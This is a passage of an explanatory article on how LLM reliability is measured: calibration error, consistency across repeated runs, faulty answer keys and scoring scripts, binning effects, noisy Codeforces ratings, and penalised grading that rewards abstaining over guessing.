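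On the longest tasks, failures were also concentrated in a few places. Outside the two groups that contained most of the suspect tasks, models completed 74.4% of the 20-step tasks, compared with the 41.4% expected if each step failed independently at the rate measured on separate tasks. Part of this difference comes from the grading, which checks the final result and only the earlier steps that later ones depend on. But in most of the failed runs, the model did the work correctly and then delivered the result wrongly, and nearly all of those runs came from two of the simulated systems.

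### Long research tasks

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 36 tasks that take hours, such as speeding up a program or training a small model. An agent starts with code that works but is slow or weak, and repeatedly tries to improve it within a time limit. Scores run from 0 for no improvement to 1, so the paper measures consistency as the standard deviation of a task's score over three trials, averaged across tasks.

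Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 11 main models and was also the most consistent, with an average standard deviation of 0.099. Kimi K2.6 scored well above the weakest models but was among the least consistent, at 0.189. Grok 4.20 had a below-average score but a standard deviation of only 0.127.

Xu and colleagues describe capability and stability as correlated but distinct. In their figures, the correlation between average score and standard deviation is −0.59, so models with higher average scores tend to vary less. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation is only −0.22, which is too weak to establish any relationship among the ten remaining models.

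Claude Opus 4.6 also benefits from the scoring scale. It averaged the maximum score of 1 on several tasks, which is possible only if all three trials were perfect and therefore had no variation. It scored 0 on every trial of another task, speeding up a Fourier transform, and that counts as perfectly steady too. The stability figures also need some caution because the average scores reported with them are higher than those in the main results for every model, 0.77 instead of 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers don't explain the difference.

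Models with a larger standard deviation across trials tended to have best scores further above their averages (correlation 0.84). A developer who reports only the best of three attempts can therefore make an inconsistent model look more capable than a consistent one with the same average.

### Three properties, three trends

Across the dashboard's 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is 0.91 for the calibration score, 0.53 for AUROC and 0.43 for outcome consistency.

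Better calibration is therefore the safest prediction. On a fixed benchmark, a more accurate model will usually have a lower ECE than an overconfident predecessor, even if it is no better at assessing its own limits. The improvement can disappear on harder tasks because of the hard-easy effect. A lower ECE is evidence that a model has learned to assess its own limits only if its confidence also changes with task difficulty, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in Michael and colleagues' lifespan predictions.

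Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, but there is little evidence of a general trend. A correlation of 0.53 among 15 related models is weak support, and the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest AUROCs. *Humanity's First Exam*, *APIFlow-Bench* and *AutoLab* did not measure confidence, so their results can't show whether models released since mid-2026 do any better.

The correlation of 0.43 between accuracy and consistency understates the relationship, because an agent that consistently fails also gets a high consistency score. Leaving out the agent with 16.7% accuracy raises the correlation to 0.66. *Humanity's First Exam* and *APIFlow-Bench* provide fairly strong evidence that, on tasks a model can solve, the best models repeat their successes much more often than small ones do. However, most of the gain in consistency between successive large models is what higher accuracy alone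 would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency improved by more than that on simple questions, but only at high reasoning effort, and nobody has published comparable repeated results for it on long agent tasks.

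## How much of the divergence comes from the way it is measured?

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score and a grade for each answer, and a fault in either changes the result. Flawed questions and answer keys explain about an eighth to a fifth of recent models' calibration error on one widely used exam. In another test, a faulty scoring rule lowered the accuracy of five small models by 65 points. But some gaps between confidence and accuracy are too large for such faults to explain.

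### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. If the answer key is wrong for ten of those 80 questions, the model's measured accuracy falls to 70%. Its confidence is still 0.8, so a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 10 percentage points.

Researchers at Amazon found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on the 26, and calibration improved more than any other reliability measure. Consistency didn't reliably improve, probably because a wrong answer key produces the same wrong grade every time, and repeated failure counts as consistent.

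*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual checks of these tasks with checks by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models read transcripts of failed runs and could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed company policy and reasonably met the customer's needs. This procedure can't find answer keys that accept wrong work, so removing the tasks it identifies will tend to raise accuracy and make agents look less overconfident.

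In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Experts approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. The table shows results before and after the corrections, for the whole exam and for the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, whole exam | Calibration error, whole exam | Accuracy, corrected questions | Calibration error, corrected questions |
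|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |

The exam's calibration error is in percentage points, and the gaps are squared before they are averaged, so it isn't directly comparable with ECE. In each case it fell by about as much as accuracy rose. The models' average confidence over the whole exam barely changed, but more of their answers counted as right. The models were 2 to 11 points less confident on questions with faulty wording than on the repaired versions.

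Across the seven models with full results, the corrections removed between 12% and 20% of the calibration error on the whole exam. The true share could be larger, because some of the unsettled questions may also have wrong answers. It could also be smaller, because the experts saw proposed answers from several models while making corrections and may have copied the models' shared mistakes into the new key.

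### Right answers that the scoring program misses

Even with a correct answer key, scores can be wrong if the scoring program can't find the model's answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports such a fault in its own test of open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The study used five benchmarks. In SST-2, the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. In AG News, it identifies the topic of a news item, and in MNLI, how two sentences are related. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests that require more reasoning, with four and ten options respectively. Every model answered the same 500 examples from each benchmark in five prompt variants: a plain request, one with the instruction moved, one with three solved examples added, one with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and one without the instruction. The temperature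 was 0 throughout.

On ARC-Challenge, the five main models averaged 14.2% accuracy when they reasoned step by step and 79.6% over the other four variants. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter, so a response that ended with "so the answer is B" counted as wrong even when B was correct.

The researchers then searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", and average accuracy rose to 75.5%. When they instead had each model give its answer as a single letter after its reasoning, accuracy rose to 80.8%. So step-by-step reasoning had barely lowered accuracy. Comparing the faulty grades with the models' confidence would have made the models look about 65 points more overconfident than they were.

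Accuracy far below chance is a good sign of this kind of fault, and the same data seems to contain another example. On SST-2, a task with two possible answers, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model differed by 91.6 points between its best and worst prompts, so it was at most 8.4% on the worst. The model is trained to reason before answering but had only 32 tokens for its response, so the program probably found no answer in most cases.

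Karmakar and Chatterjee count this difference as sensitivity to the prompt. Across ten models, they found no reliable relationship between model size and sensitivity, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark. With so few models, one of which had such an extreme result, they could have detected only a strong relationship.

### Moving the instruction

Three of the prompt variants kept the instruction next to the question. Another put the instruction and the list of labels before the text, and asked for the answer after it. This variant lowered accuracy for all five main models on both SST-2 and AG News. The drops ranged from 6 points for Phi-4-mini on SST-2 (92.1% to 86.0%) to 47 points for Llama-3.2-3B on AG News (74.7% to 27.6%). The change had no consistent effect on ARC-Challenge or MMLU-Pro, where accuracy moved by about 6 points at most. On MNLI, only two of the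 five models clearly lost accuracy.

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a model may treat a single sentence as text to continue if the instruction is too far away, whereas a longer question makes the task obvious. If they are right, some of the lost accuracy again comes from responses that contain no recognisable label. Mistral-7B's accuracy of 43.4% on SST-2 is consistent with this explanation because it is below chance.

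*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) supports this explanation more generally. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared rigid answer matching with grading by a language model that judged meaning. Rigid matching often exaggerated the effect of the prompt, and the paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. However, a response without a valid label is still a failure for a company whose software needs one.

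Two research groups could report very different accuracies for the same model on AG News, even if both used reasonable prompts. Rewording had much less effect on average scores in the function-calling audit.

### Different ways of getting a confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the model to state its confidence as a decimal after each answer, and also calculated its confidence from token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, the stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the calculated confidence.

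| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Grading errors can't explain this much overconfidence. Even if the models' true accuracy were twice as high as measured, their stated confidence would still be more than 30 points too high. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by less than 10 points for four of the five models. On the other four benchmarks, which were easier, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as token probabilities.

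Sometimes the models didn't state a usable confidence. With the plain prompt on SST-2, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies contained a number that the program could read. This rose to 94.2% when the researchers moved the instruction, and to 32.4% when they kept the plain prompt but asked for a percentage. They left out any combination of model, benchmark and prompt for which less than 80% of replies were readable. An ECE calculated from only the readable replies could be misleading, because a model may state a number more often on some kinds of question than on others.

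Measuring confidence from token probabilities also requires a choice. Suppose a response has a 0.3 probability of beginning with "A", a 0.1 probability of beginning with another valid letter, and a 0.6 probability of beginning with "The". The model's confidence in A is 0.3 if we use the raw probability, or 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if we count only valid letters. Researchers publish ECEs based on both versions under the same name.

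Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, switching between the versions changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066. Some of this change came from another inconsistency in the researchers' program, which used one rule to identify the model's answer and a different rule to grade it. With a single rule for both, the average change was 0.114 and the median was 0.017. The choice of version usually makes little difference, but it occasionally affects whether a model looks well calibrated.

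Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used three formats to measure the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. The rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so a model that expressed relatively high confidence in an answer in one format often expressed low confidence in it in another.

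If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-2(1-p)=3p-2$$

This is positive whenever p is above two-thirds, so a model that was 90% sure should always answer. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 27% of those questions.

### What bins do to ECE

Even with sound grades and confidences, ECE depends on the bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.85 and gets 95% of them right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.95 and gets 85% right. With ten equal-width bins, each half falls in its own bin with a gap of 0.10, so ECE is 0.10. With five, both halves share the bin from 0.8 to 1, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so ECE is 0. Underconfidence in one half cancels overconfidence in the other, as can also happen when an evaluator pools different subjects.

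Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each. Accuracy in a small bin will differ from confidence by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as calibration error. If a bin holds ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model, each with a confidence of 0.8, the gap between accuracy and confidence will be about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 answers, it will be about 0.01.

GPT-5.5's ECE of 0.110 on τ-bench comes from only 78 attempts. Over that many attempts, a perfectly calibrated agent with similar accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 if all its confidences fell into one bin, and 0.08 if they were spread evenly over five. Chance may therefore account for a good part of GPT-5.5's error, but not for much of Claude 3 Haiku's 0.671.

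Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are largest when accuracy is near 50%, so they can make a more accurate model look better calibrated than it is. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that changing the bin size can reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration among image classifiers.

Stated confidences cause a further problem because they cluster on a few values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly stated round values such as 90, 95 and 100 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its ECE differed by up to 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because small shifts in the bin boundaries moved many answers into different bins.

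Large differences in calibration usually remain when the number of bins changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested two models in many languages with 5 to 25 bins, and both were much better calibrated in English at every bin count. With ten or more bins, Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) in the other languages stayed between 0.228 and 0.233.

Small differences in measured calibration are less trustworthy. Ghosh and colleagues also estimated confidence from the models' internal activations, and the ECE of these estimates was 0.034 with 10 bins but 0.050 with 15. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared eight correction methods for image classifiers and found that their ranking varied greatly with the calibration measure used.

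### Flat confidence

ECE's other main weakness is that a model gets a perfect score if it always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, and changing the bins doesn't fix this.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) tested a deliberately useless correction on an image classifier with 85.1% accuracy. The correction replaced every confidence with the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 other images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy stayed the same, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have made the useless correction look like the best one. However, the Brier score, calculated over all classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

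*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the most extreme case, in which a model answers every question wrongly, always states 0% confidence, and therefore has a calibration error of zero.

Models' confidence scores can be nearly constant in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly.

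| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of agreement, but it also had half the resolution, so it was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, it never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. Assigning the same confidence of 0.28 to every answer would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.202. This constant confidence would have ranked above both stated confidence and agreement on ECE, although it is the least useful of the three.

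### Is it fair to compare models with different accuracies?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. They argue that a more accurate model can get a better ECE or Brier score just by making fewer mistakes, so the scores don't allow a fair comparison of how two models assign confidence.

One study compared eight pairs of model configurations on five benchmarks. Some pairs were a small and a large version of a model, and others were the same model with more and less reasoning. Across the 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in expected calibration error (ECE), so the more accurate configuration usually had the lower ECE.

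Their explanation can be put into a formula. Suppose models A and B have the same distribution of confidence among their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution among their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. If both are overconfident in every bin, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}_A-\mathrm{ECE}_B=(a_B-a_A)(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

If two models both average 0.95 confidence when they are right and 0.85 when they are wrong, the one that is 10 points more accurate has an ECE 0.09 lower.

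Even without a correction, higher accuracy doesn't always mean a better Brier score. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score.

Yang and colleagues propose three ways of matching two models before comparing their calibration:

- keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which left a median of 78% of the questions
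- reweight the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's
- have both models judge the same answers, one written by each of them

On the TriviaQA benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 71.7% and an ECE of 0.206 for its stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 41.4% and an ECE of 0.328. Reweighting to the smaller model's accuracy raised the larger model's ECE to 0.400, which made the smaller model appear better calibrated.

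Matching reversed the ranking in 265 of 720 comparisons, or 37%. These comparisons include ECE and the Brier score, three sources of confidence and all three ways of matching. Reversals were much more common when the two accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

Many of the reversals were fragile. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, only 122 of the 265 persisted in at least 95% of the samples. They also checked whether at least one way of matching reversed the ranking for each combination of pair, benchmark and source of confidence. For ECE, this happened in 86 of 120 combinations, but in only 31 when the differences before and after matching both had to be statistically distinguishable from zero. For the Brier score, the same requirement reduced the count from 84 to 45.

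### Testing the remedy

Reweighting gives a sensible result for two models that always state a confidence of 0.95, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35. To lower the first model's accuracy to 60%, reweighting gives each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. Out of 100 answers, the 90 right ones then count as 60 and the 10 wrong ones count as 40. The first model's ECE becomes 0.35, the same as the second's, as it should be because both models assign confidence in the same way.

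But now consider a model that always states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0, and a user can take its confidence at face value. The same weights bring its accuracy down to 60% and raise its ECE to 0.30. If we compare it with another perfectly calibrated model, which always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, the result depends on the accuracy we choose for matching:

| Comparison | ECE of the model that states 0.9 | ECE of the model that states 0.6 |
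|---|---|---|
| Without matching | 0 | 0 |
| Both at 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both at 90% accuracy | 0 | 0.30 |

Yang and colleagues' method reweights the more accurate model downwards, so in this example it would favour the less accurate one.

Keeping only the questions with shared outcomes can have the opposite effect. Suppose the less accurate model also misses every question that the more accurate one misses. Out of 100 questions, both models get the same 60 right and the same 10 wrong, so accuracy on those 70 is 86%. The model that states 0.9 then has an ECE of 0.04, and the one that states 0.6 has an ECE of 0.26. In Yang and colleagues' data, the two methods agreed 79% of the time on whether to reverse a ranking, but for these two models they rank different models first, even though neither has any calibration error on the full 100 questions.

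Calibration measures how often answers at a given confidence are right, so selecting or reweighting answers by whether they are right changes the result. With the weights above, a perfectly calibrated model's answers at a confidence of 0.9 become 60% right, and those at 0.99 become 94% right, so the model looks overconfident wherever its confidence was correctly below 100%.

Reweighting assumes that the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers stay comparable when accuracy changes, as Yang and colleagues state in an appendix. That is plausible for a model like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty in the lifespan predictions. It is much less plausible for models that adjust well to hard questions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lowered its confidence almost as much as the task required.

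Having both models judge the same answers avoids this problem, because it doesn't select answers by outcome. But it measures how well a model judges a pool that includes another model's answers, while a user usually wants to know whether to trust the model's confidence in its own answers.

For that user, the ordinary ECE is the relevant figure, despite its faults. If two models both state 0.95 and one is right only 60% of the time, that model's confidence is more misleading. The matched figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a larger model handles its mistakes better or just makes fewer of them. AUROC and the average confidence in wrong answers also help answer that question, and reweighting right and wrong answers changes neither of them.

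## What does a single leaderboard number hide, and what would show it?

A benchmark can produce thousands of graded responses for each model, but a leaderboard usually shows one number per model. The rest of the information disappears in four steps:

1. A grader marks each response right or wrong. This discards the model's confidence, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a confident mistake.
2. The evaluator makes one attempt per item or averages several. Either way, the score doesn't show which items the model solves every time and which it solves only sometimes.
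3. The evaluator pools subjects, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.
4. The leaderboard lists the models in order, often without error bars, so a lead that could easily be noise looks like a real one.

A composite score can hide a model's weakness in one category. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each, so a model that scores 80 in all four categories ties with one that scores 95 in three and 35 in the fourth.

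A single run can give a representative overall score and still hide how much results on individual tasks vary. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software bugs and prove the fixes correct, ran seven configurations four times each on 500 tasks. For each configuration, the single run in the main results scored within 0.9 points of the four-run average, but results on individual tasks were much less stable from run to run.

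### Solved once or solved every time

Zhou, Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy overstates what a model can do without retries in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and ran each model five times with each of two prompts. Accuracy was 2.4 to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems that the model solved on all five runs.

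Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap. With the longer prompt, its accuracy was almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 52.8% | One attempt at each task |
| Solved at least once in five runs | 66% to 80% | 59% to 63% | Free retries and an automatic check |
| Solved on all five runs | 36% | 43% | The same task many times, with every result final |

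The study doesn't report the values in the middle row, but they must fall in these ranges to be consistent with its figures for accuracy and for the variance within problems.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that when automatic tests can recognise a working program, solving more problems at least once translates directly into a higher success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore be the better choice for such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be better for a program that has to process the same kind of invoice correctly every night, because it solves a larger share of the problems within its ability every time. If a task comes up only once and nobody can undo a mistake, the choice depends on accuracy, which is about equal for the two models.

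A difference of seven problems out of 100 isn't large, but it grew to 14 with the shorter prompt (33% against 47%), while the models' accuracies differed by only 3.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues explain that gaps tend to be largest for models of middling accuracy, which have the most room for mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same room, so this can't explain the difference between them. With the longer prompt, Gemini lost 36% of the most a model with its accuracy could lose over five runs, and Claude lost 20%.

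Newer models have the same kind of gap on harder work. In three attempts at each game-development task in *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 18 tasks at least once but only ten, or 34.5% of all the tasks, every time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one task (3.4%) every time.

### A rating that moved by 349 points

Some leaderboard numbers are much noisier than accuracy. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its participants with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, and AI developers quote Codeforces ratings for their models. The chance that a participant with rating $r_A$ finishes ahead of one with rating $r_B$ is

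$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}$$

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, ran five models three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 on the first run, 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third. Under the Elo formula, the 349-point gap between the first and third runs means that the first-run MiniMax-M2 would finish ahead of the third-run one 88% of the time. DeepSeek v3.1's rating rose by 215 points between its first and third runs, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948.

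Averaged over three runs, MiniMax-M2 was more than 300 points behind Kimi K2, but the two would have seemed close if each developer had published only the first run.

Part of this instability comes from the rating scale. A contest in the study has about seven problems, and the rating depends on the model's rank among the human participants, so solving one more problem can change the rating a lot. In one contest in the hardest division, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points. That difference alone changes an average over eight contests by about 169 points. By comparison, solving one more task on a 500-task benchmark raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

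The rating also depends on choices that developers often don't report. Zheng and colleagues let the models submit several solutions per problem, and Codeforces penalises failed submissions that come before a successful one. Submitting the successful solution first instead of last changed a contest rating by up to 394 points. The choice of contests had a larger effect, with DeepSeek v3.1 scoring 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4.

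DeepSeek published a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later gave 1,530 for the same version. Without the details of both tests, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference came from the contests, the order of submissions or chance. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the contests and submission order the same and running each model several times.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

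Scoring each answer as 1 or 0 discards information that more runs can't recover, and it may also affect how developers train their models. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and nothing by saying "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that models keep guessing when uncertain because developers optimise them for tests like this.

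"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a flawed answer. The paper also gives an example of the guessing that such grading encourages. When asked for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

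The proposed remedy is to make mistakes cost more than silence. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when it is smaller, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects this in its own test of the rule.

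*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. It gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that benchmarks state the confidence threshold t in their instructions, as some human exams do. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, the ranking depends on its size, because a higher penalty favors models that abstain more often. If the instructions state it, one model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The paper also recommends that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench adopt the rule, because a few separate hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

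A single threshold still tests only one level of caution, or "operating point", as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) puts it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by averaging over thresholds. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and we count its answer whenever c exceeds t. With the rescaled points, y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all thresholds equally likely, the average score is

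$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = cy-\frac{c^2}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\Bigl[y-(c-y)^2\Bigr]$$

The expression in brackets combines correctness with the Brier penalty, and is the reward that Damani and colleagues used in RLCR. Penalised grading is therefore closely related to the Brier score, but it tests whether a model acts sensibly at one threshold, while the Brier score covers all thresholds at once.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

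*AA-Omniscience* (2025) brought penalties for wrong answers to a public leaderboard. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the implied threshold of 0.5.

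Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and given no answer or a partial one to the other 9%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, so it gave no answer or a partial one to nearly all the questions it didn't get right.

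The hallucination rate would also be a bad way to rank models, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The net score also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a threshold of 0.75, its net score would be 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. At 0.9 it would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below the 0 that a model would score by never answering. Claude Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, but that would have to be tested.

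Penalties don't suit every task. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in areas such as coding. If automatic tests can reject a failed attempt, it wastes little more than time.

A stated penalty helps only if models respond to it, and several tests suggest that many don't. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores on hard benchmarks fell below zero. Also telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

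The wording of an instruction to abstain can greatly change how often a model does so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on 34.4% above that. When the researchers tried 20 paraphrases with a threshold of 100%, 13 made the model abstain more than 80% of the time. A poor penalised score can therefore mean that a model misjudges its chances of being right, or that it doesn't apply the rule as worded.

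### Should every benchmark report calibration?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want every benchmark report to give ECE or the Brier score alongside accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the reports for later models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They cite the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard as a step in the right direction.

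Two models can both score 90% even if one is equally confident in its right and wrong answers and the other expresses doubt where appropriate. Expected calibration error (ECE) can also miss this difference, because the first model would have an ECE of zero if it always stated 0.9 confidence. The report would therefore also need AUROC or the Brier score.

Models with similar accuracies on the Princeton dashboard had quite different ECEs, which is a good reason to report calibration. To answer the objection that calibration will improve by itself as models do, Hu and colleagues also cite a study of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which the larger ones were no better calibrated. That study is weaker evidence because it measured how errors accumulate as a model generates text, rather than whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

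Another objection is that users prefer direct answers to hedged ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a company doesn't have to show users the model's confidence. If the confidence is reliable, the company can use it to decide when to search for more information, ask a question or pass the case to a person.

### Should precision replace capability?

In *Grouping the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) compares models to marksmen, whose shots can be close to the target on average but widely scattered, or tightly grouped in the wrong place. He argues that the leading models' average output is already on target, and that customers should now choose between them by how tightly their results cluster. His grouping score is the share of tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

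The evidence comes from six programming tasks, which Claude Opus 4.8 attempted five times each. It passed five of the tasks every time but failed the sixth every time, because it stored a number in a type too small to hold it. Andrikopoulos says a consistent error like this needs only an adjustment. When he added one rule about it to the model's instructions, the model passed the sixth task on all five attempts.

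A model's failures are worth reading before trying to fix them. When a later model attempted the sixth task five times without help, its four failures all had the same cause, and the same rule fixed them, although a single pass in five had looked like scatter. As a result, Andrikopoulos no longer diagnoses scatter from the pass rate alone.

It is a weaker argument for a new ranking. A model that failed all six tasks every time would have a perfect grouping score, so customers would still need to see its accuracy. Models also still differ widely in accuracy. The 16 models in Zhou and colleagues' test had accuracies between 31% and 86% with the longer prompt, and the best model on AA-Omniscience v1.1 misses a fifth of the questions. Andrikopoulos found no scatter in Claude Opus 4.8 and didn't compare it with a rival, so the test can't show that precision separates the leading models.

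### In defence of one number

Sorting by accuracy is a quick way for a customer to narrow down dozens of models, and it mostly matches the order from sorting by consistency across runs. In Zhou and colleagues' data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.985 with the share of problems solved on all five runs. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 models, ranking by that share instead of accuracy reverses only two with the longer prompt and seven with the shorter one.

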